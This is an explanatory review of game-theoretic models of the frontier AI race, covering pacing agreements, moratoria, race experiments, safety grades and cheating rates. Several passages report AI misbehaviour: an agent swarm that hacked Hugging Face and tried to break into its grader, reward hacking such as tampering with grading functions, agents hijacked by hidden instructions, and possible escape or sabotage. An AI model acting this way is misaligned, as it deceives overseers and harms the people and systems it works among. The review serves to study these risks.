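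The calculation compares leading only with following, so it assumes that somebody will deploy the system. But a rival who believes that the other would wait can also wait, so that nobody deploys. In the example, deploying would bring −10 and waiting would bring 0, so the rival should wait. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), makes a similar point about a game in which two rivals each choose once whether to build or pause. When the risk of disaster is low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by building whatever the other does. When the risk is higher, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each still prefers to build if the other builds, but prefers to pause if the other pauses. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change happens at a risk of 10%.

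Tan discusses a similar 2025 result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of coming first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals who have not yet started, whereas his describes a race in which each takes the other's progress for granted. The two results are compatible. The size of a disaster does not influence a developer who is sure that a rival will go ahead, but it gives both a strong reason to stop if each can trust the other to stop too. Studying whether such trust can develop requires models in which rivals respond to each other over time, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

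### Do more competitors make the race worse?

In the basic race, the danger grows quickly with the number of teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that more competitors are worse. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of coming first, and safety, which makes the resulting system less dangerous. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, when it does, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

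They also find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, each keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to do more harm than good. The reasoning resembles Tan's. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would affect the companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita added that companies in this position may sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry. This could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

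Gan (2026) puts illustrative numbers on the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend making its systems more capable. Faster progress brings it closer to a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make them safe. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He sets the strength of the competition so that three companies would choose this pace, then varies the number of companies.

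The table compares Gan's results with those of the basic race (no information, μ = 1.5 and e = 1) and of Polborn's model (the stronger reward for loose limits). The models measure different things, so only the direction of change within each column is informative.

| Number of competitors | Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 75% |
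| 5 | 70% | 38% | 81% |

In Polborn's model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes them slightly more careful. His formula suggests a larger improvement, to 32% with five players, but it only rules out gains from very small changes. At 32%, a player would still gain by loosening its limits by 5% at once, and that gain disappears only at about 38%.

The models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk-taking because they differ on whose recklessness can cause a disaster. In the basic race, a team that cuts safety suffers for it only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. The benefit of a small cut stays the same, so teams take more risks when there are more of them. In Polborn's model, the loosest technology endangers everyone, even if its owner does not win the prize. A player that loosens its limits risks its own survival however many rivals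 it has. Since a small advantage is less likely to win against many rivals, players have less reason to loosen their limits when there are more of them. Polborn's model is more realistic on this point if one developer's system can cause a catastrophe without first winning the market, as seems likely for a misaligned system able to escape control.

Gan's result also depends on how the danger adds up. He assumes that, at a given pace, the total danger is the same however many companies there are, so each company in a larger field is responsible for a smaller share and takes less account of it. If each company's research carries a fixed amount of danger instead, the pressure to race is greatest with three companies and declines after that. The total danger still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five companies, because more companies are doing dangerous work.

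The basic race also has an exception, in which having more teams can be safer. This can happen when teams know only their own capability and ability matters much more than recklessness. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The models' results are much more consistent for the step from one developer to two than for further increases, because a developer without rivals has nobody to race. They give less support to the idea that merging five companies into three, or three into two, would make the race safe. Even two rivals, such as the United States and China, could push each other into taking very large risks.

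### One winner takes all

The models are least convincing if coming second is nearly as good as coming first. In Gan's model with three companies, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if a head start is half as valuable, and rises to 81% if it is twice as valuable. If speed brings no advantage in the competition for the prize, the chance falls to 12%. If the companies chose the common pace that was best for all of them together, the chance would be 6% and development would take 69 months rather than 18.

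The remaining difference, between 12% and 6%, arises because each company still ignores most of the danger it imposes on the others. This neglect also makes competition for the prize more harmful. If each company fully accounted for the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, ignoring the danger to others explains slightly more of the problem than the prize does.

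A race can be dangerous without a single winner, since Polborn's players could be competing for market share. But sharing the prize can remove much of the pressure to take risks. In the earlier example of Tan's model, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the system's value would make both rivals wait until deployment was good for the two of them together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats the winner's advantage as a number between 0 and 1, and assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. It concludes that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

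Gan finds another way to remove the winner's advantage, which is for every company to immediately publish everything it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace best for the group. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals could read the rest. Publication would also help people who want to misuse AI, a danger Gan's model does not include.

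### Safety always costs speed

Competition may encourage developers to take precautions that also improve their products. For example, an AI system that follows instructions reliably is safer in some respects and easier to sell. The argument that rivals cut corners therefore applies only to precautions that delay a release or make the product less useful, such as long tests or limits on what a system may do alone. These may well be the precautions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe, because customers cannot easily tell whether a developer has taken them.

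Cheaper or more effective safety research would reduce the risk, but it would also make speed less dangerous, so companies would race faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 63% if the three companies keep the same pace, but only to 66% once they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of those resources on safety.

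### Disaster strikes everyone alike

Tan's result depends heavily on this assumption. If only the company that deployed the system suffered from a disaster, the threshold at which going first becomes attractive would rise from 12.5 to 62.5 in the example, and a worse disaster would raise it further. Tan therefore proposes that developers put down a deposit that they lose if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as the rivals' joint interest requires, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one of the two. No company could pay this for a global catastrophe, as Tan accepts, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

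A disaster might also mainly harm people who have no stake in the race. In that case, even rivals who cooperated perfectly would take too much risk, which makes the conclusions more worrying. Gan's 6% is the best outcome for the companies and does not include what everyone else would lose.

The chance of a disaster may also depend on who deploys the system. Suppose one of Tan's rivals believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but the other's only 70%. It would then expect to lose 60 instead of 40 by following, so it has more reason to go first. Tan calls this extra reason the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers who worry most about a catastrophe may hurry the most. Both rivals can believe that their own system is safer, although at most one can be right.

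### Teams know the risk

Real developers don't know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, although every team in the basic race does. During the Second World War, some American physicists feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, decided to go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn considers this precision a fantasy, because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Physicists sometimes chose the wrong one, as when an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated because they had overlooked the contribution of one ingredient.

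Errors of this kind make a race more dangerous if they lead a developer to underestimate the risk. A developer who thinks a disaster is unlikely behaves much like one who badly wants to win, and in Polborn's model the others follow it. The most optimistic developer could then set the pace for all of them even if the rest judge the danger correctly, as in the unilateralist's curse.

But uncertainty can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can each release an AI system immediately or test it first. Neither knows whether its system is safe, but a release reveals the answer, and a company can withdraw an unsafe system. If the risk that a system is unsafe is fairly low, the companies may release too early, because the first to enter the market gains a lasting advantage. At higher risk, each may wait for the other to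 release first, even when both would earn more by releasing together. When the risk is higher still, both test first and decide from the results whether to release, which is also the best choice for them jointly.

Greater danger therefore slows the companies down in this model, whereas it makes no difference to the rivals in Tan's model. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can survive a competitor's mistake and learn from it. That is reasonable for a faulty product but not for a system that nobody can withdraw, because a company that waited to learn from its release would suffer the same disaster as the company that released it.

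## Can rivals hold back without being forced to?

In most of the models where rivals cut corners, each team chooses its level of care only once. Real developers can watch what their rivals release and change speed from month to month. If each company expects the others to hold back only as long as it does, restraint might last without a law or treaty. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to try.

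### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He was also worried about a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, unasked, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

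Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

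Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and thought companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from coordinating.

Others doubted the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving, saying a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors catching up. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied to Anthropic and OpenAI that "you guys are the frontier", so they could simply agree not to build what they feared (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports both reactions).

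Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. President Trump rejected it within two days, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He then called the worries about AI "a hoax", according to Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), China objected because Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, even though he had also written that global pacing would require China's cooperation.

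On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves.

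So nothing outside the companies forces them to slow down. Whether they could do so voluntarily, as Sacks suggested, depends on what each would gain by not slowing down when the others did.

### Two firms that can watch each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to Amodei's call. They ask when two firms that care only about their own profits would slow down without government intervention.

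Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Firm i's capability, Aᵢ, is its total past progress. The frontier, A, is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, X, represents the state of alignment research and society's preparedness. It rises at a constant speed, g, which is slower than racing. The danger depends on the frontier's distance above the threshold, D = A − X.

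There is no danger as long as D is zero or less. Above the threshold, the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet) is

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D)

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(D) starts at zero and can grow with distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

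so its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. Each firm maximises its expected future profits, discounted at rate r:

Vᵢ = ∫ exp(−rt − Λ(t)) · exp(αAᵢ(t) − βAⱼ(t)) dt

Λ(t) is the hazard that has built up by time t, and exp(−Λ(t)) is the chance that no disaster has happened yet.

Fudenberg and Koh compare firms that race, going at full speed whatever happens, with firms that pace, going at full speed up to the safety threshold and then rising with it at speed g. If two pacing firms are level and slightly above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. But if the frontier is very far above the threshold, even pacing firms keep racing, because waiting for the threshold to catch up would take too long.

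Suppose racing raises a firm's profit by 60% a year, its rival's racing lowers it by 40%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. If the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold, there are three cases.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing | Racing adds 10 points of growth, which outweighs the danger |
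| 10% to 30% a year | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm whose rival always races does best to race too |
| Above 30% a year | Pacing | A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

In general, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth both firms give up by pacing together. The upper limit is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

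The middle case fits the companies' situation best if they sincerely want to slow down but keep racing. With a hazard rate of 20% and a discount rate of 30%, pacing is worth 50% more to each firm than racing. If they race anyway, the chance of a disaster within five years is 63%. One firm cannot avoid this outcome alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Firms can sustain pacing if both keep to the safe speed until one breaks away, and then both race forever.

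The size of the danger matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because the leader controls the frontier and can remove the danger by slowing down, at least until the other firm catches up. Faster safety progress also helps, because firms then give up less speed by keeping to the threshold.

However, the model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, which real developers don't know. In the example, a firm that put the hazard at 5% a year would race whatever its rival did, even if the rival correctly put it at 40%. Pacing therefore requires every firm at the front to take the danger seriously. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but they might waste the time they gain, or alignment research might need more capable models to study.

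### What rivals cannot see

A company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by assuming a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag, L. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but too late to undo the lead.

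The lag matters only when the hazard is in a middle range. Below that range, no pacing agreement can last even with a very short lag, and above it, pacing can last whatever the lag. Within the range, pacing can last only if the lag stays under a maximum, which with the numbers above is about six months at a hazard rate of 12% a year and almost three years at 20%. When pacing is only slightly better than racing, even a short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting embedded evaluators.

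Their version with a lag probably understates the problem, because it treats a model as harmless until its release. A misaligned model could escape or sabotage research while only the company's staff were using it.

This finding and the basic race's result, that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, can both hold because teams in the two models see different things and can respond differently. In the basic race, teams learn who is ahead, but nobody can respond if one of them then gambles. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know their starting positions. They need to find out whether the other is keeping to the agreed speed, and they can speed up if it is not.

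Learning where rivals stand in a race can make it worse, but companies that know their rivals are keeping to an agreed pace may be less likely to start one. A public report on a company's unreleased models would give rivals both kinds of information. An evaluator who confirmed only that the company was keeping to the agreed pace would reassure its rivals without telling them how close the race was.

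Even with perfect transparency, two firms in the middle case may race because each expects the other to.

### How strong is the incentive to race?

Gan measures the incentive by how much a month's delay would have to reduce risk before a company accepted it. He measures risk as the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. If the three companies chose their pace jointly, they would accept another month whenever it lowered that sum by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company that is racing would accept it only if the sum fell by at least 8.3 points, 33 times as much.

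The 8.3 points have three parts. Profits that arrive later are worth less, which accounts for 0.25. Each company also counts only a third of the danger that its own research creates, so it demands three times the reduction, which adds 0.50. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership, because a month's delay improves the rivals' chances. In symbols, the total is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

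where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (a half).

The head start can have this effect without guaranteeing a win. In Gan's model, a company that finishes a year before two equally fast rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

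The size of the contest's part depends heavily on how Gan set up the model. He assumes that racing companies devote half of their compute to capability research, calculates that they would do this only if they demanded 8.3 points for a month's delay, and attributes to the contest whatever the other two causes cannot explain. He does not measure how much real companies gain from being early. The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. If it carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the total falls to 1.7 points and the contest's part to about 1, which is still the largest part but much smaller than before.

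Gan is pessimistic about voluntary restraint. If one of the three companies slows to the best common pace, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement from binding all three to that pace. A pledge by all of them would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. A short slowdown also does much less than a long one. If the companies can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, even the best common pace leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

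Gan also applies the model to the White House accord. If the accord's audits led every company to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%, even though the companies would speed up in response. Adding a common limit on speed would lower the risk to 4%.

In Gan's model, each company picks one research share for the whole period, so nobody can notice a broken pledge and respond. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, which is why some of their pledges hold. Gan also attributes a third of the danger to each company's research, so two thirds remain when one company stops, whereas a leader that holds back in Fudenberg and Koh's model can remove all of the danger for a time. Gan accepts that allowing companies to react to each other could change his results. His figures are better evidence of how much a company would gain by cheating than of whether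 its rivals would notice and respond.

### When would states choose a moratorium?

Governments face a similar choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues imagine two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make development completely safe. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. A state that pauses can still win, but racing improves its chances. When two equal states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible and only one races, the racing state wins 82% of the time.

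Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. W is the winner's advantage, so when W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Roussel and colleagues derive formulas for how large C must be before each state prefers to pause, which give the thresholds below. A threshold of 2 would mean that a catastrophe must be twice as bad as winning is good.

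| State | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, winner takes all | Always | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Equal rivals follow the same pattern as Fudenberg and Koh's firms. There is a wide middle range in which each state pauses only if the other does, so two states could want a moratorium and still fail to get one because neither trusts the other.

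A large lead can make it harder for rivals to agree to pause. If a catastrophe is two and a half times as bad as winning is good, two equal states could agree to pause. But if one is well ahead, the leader pauses while the other races, because racing raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This complicates Amodei's plan to keep China behind while seeking its cooperation, because a secure lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down but can give China more reason to keep racing.

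Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. The reactions of September 2026 show that this growing fear may have little effect on a particular leader. A leader who considers the danger a hoax thinks racing has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and so has no reason to pause, however bad a catastrophe would be.

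A pause may also be less attractive in reality than in the model, where a state that pauses and wins always builds a safe system. The model has only two states, which each choose once, and it leaves out domestic politics and how either state could check that the other had paused.

### What people do in a race

All of these results assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people actually behave, using the choices of 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one rival to develop a technology.

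In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also earned them more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

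These rules strongly reward a little recklessness. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they share the prize and each ends with 59 points. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player takes the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even in the group with a maximum risk of 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants responded to their rivals' choices. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or their prediction that people with a greater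 taste for risk would choose Unsafe more often.

This somewhat supports the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do, and that one reckless move can prompt others. It offers less hope that danger will deter people. Fernández Domingos and Han's theory predicts that if players nearly always copy the most successful strategy, Unsafe play should almost disappear as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but real people's behavior hardly changed.

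The evidence is limited, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals' moves only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt everyone. That could make people more careful about starting a race or, as in Tan's model, more anxious to win one. The participants also could not talk to each other or make promises, and they were not executives with shareholders, colleagues and months to think.

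### What language models do in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
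| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how differently the players made their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to danger much more sharply than people did. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its choices depended very little on what its rival had just done.

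Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. With three, four and five players respectively, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Because the payments also changed with group size, these races don't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

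These results are even weaker evidence about how an AI system would advise a real developer. Telling a model that the company's executive liked or disliked risk changed its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate test of understanding, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make cautious or reckless choices without working out their consequences. If a company asked an AI system whether to match a rival's pace, the answer might mostly reflect the attitude toward risk in the company's question.

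### Rivals who do not join

The models of restraint assume that every relevant competitor is included, but real agreements have outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, Roussel and colleagues model two states, and Gan leaves out foreign developers. If a third firm joined Fudenberg and Koh's race and never slowed down, it would eventually have the most advanced AI, and the other two could no longer remove the danger by holding back. Their threat to resume racing would not deter the third firm, because it would already be racing.

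If the leading developers slow down and the others don't, the leaders can delay the frontier by no more than their lead. American companies are about six and a half months ahead of Chinese developers. If the Americans went at half speed and the Chinese kept up their pace, the Chinese would catch up after 13 months, and the frontier would then be six and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the Americans stopped completely, the Chinese would catch up after six and a half months, and the delay would be the same. This delay is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

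This may be too pessimistic. If the leaders released less capable models, or released their models later, developers who train on those models' outputs would slow down too. Tighter limits on chips could also widen the lead, which is why Amodei wants to keep them. But they are one reason the Chinese government rejected his proposal.

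## How much do developers differ in care, and has competition lowered their standards?

In a mathematical model of a race, the researcher chooses how cautious each developer is, but outsiders have to judge how cautious real developers are from what the companies publish, how their AI models behave in tests, and what the companies do when a precaution becomes expensive.

### Grades for nine companies

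The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before release and whether employees can safely report a danger. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table shows three of the domains.

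| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | F |
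| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The companies differ in how much care they take. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework.

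The gap is much smaller for existential safety, the domain most directly related to catastrophe. It covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, including its research on controlling such systems. No company scored above a D+, and all but the most careful developers failed.

Small changes in the letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and xAI missed a pass by 0.05. The widest gap between companies ranked next to each other is between Google DeepMind and Meta.

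The index is also better at measuring what companies disclose than what they do. The institute accepts that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It cannot assess how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A careful company that publishes little will therefore get a worse grade than it deserves. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and answering it is one of the indicators. The current harms domain relies more on tests of the models themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta in that domain, although Meta is well ahead of both overall.

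Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C means the experts agreed or disagreed widely.

The institute is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Strict grading probably lowers every company's grade more than it changes their ranking. Mistral objects to the ranking, and told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models. That is partly true, since companies score higher on one indicator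 if they stop users from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework.

### How often the models cheat

Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI agents' behaviour. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means finding a way to pass the check on a task without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan reasons that models often learn this habit in training and may carry it into settings where more is at stake.

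The table shows some of the results alongside the developers' grades in the AI Safety Index. The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), and the figures for the other models come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Developer's index grade | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | C | 0.8% |
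| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | F | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | C | 62.8% |

A developer's reputation predicts these results only roughly. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and models from xAI and Z.ai did badly, as their index grades would suggest. But Google DeepMind's two models are almost as far apart as the best and worst in the table. One cheated in one run out of twelve and the other, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in five out of eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than the model from xAI, a company that failed the index.

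The ranking changes with the test, too. Gray Swan also measured how often an attacker could take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Attackers succeeded least often against two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3% of the time) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%).

Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, which may explain part of the difference. The details of training probably matter as well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that grades the work. The models took them between 0% and 13.9% of the time, and the rate varied sharply with the style of post-training. If training details do matter, a company can be careful with one model and less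 careful, or less successful, with the next.

Gray Swan's figures are too coarse to rank the best models with confidence. The test has 25 scenarios. If they count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Grok 4.7's rate is above 50%, which would require cheating in at least 13 scenarios.

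Even low rates of cheating can be unsafe, because agents meet many opportunities to cheat. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

A low cheating rate is also weak evidence of how a developer would handle a dangerous model. Customers dislike agents that fake their work, so a company has a commercial reason to reduce cheating even if it cares little about catastrophe. Companies can also improve quickly. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, in what TechRadar treats as the best-known case of reward hacking, but by December OpenAI had the model with the lowest cheating rate.

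Gray Swan has ties to the industry. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported a contest it ran in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Nvidia does not seem to have gained from the partnership, since one of its models had the worst result on the hidden-instructions test, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

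### The promise to stop

Grades and tests show how companies compare at one moment. Comparing their promises over time helps show whether their standards have fallen. The most useful promises to compare are those about what they would do if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

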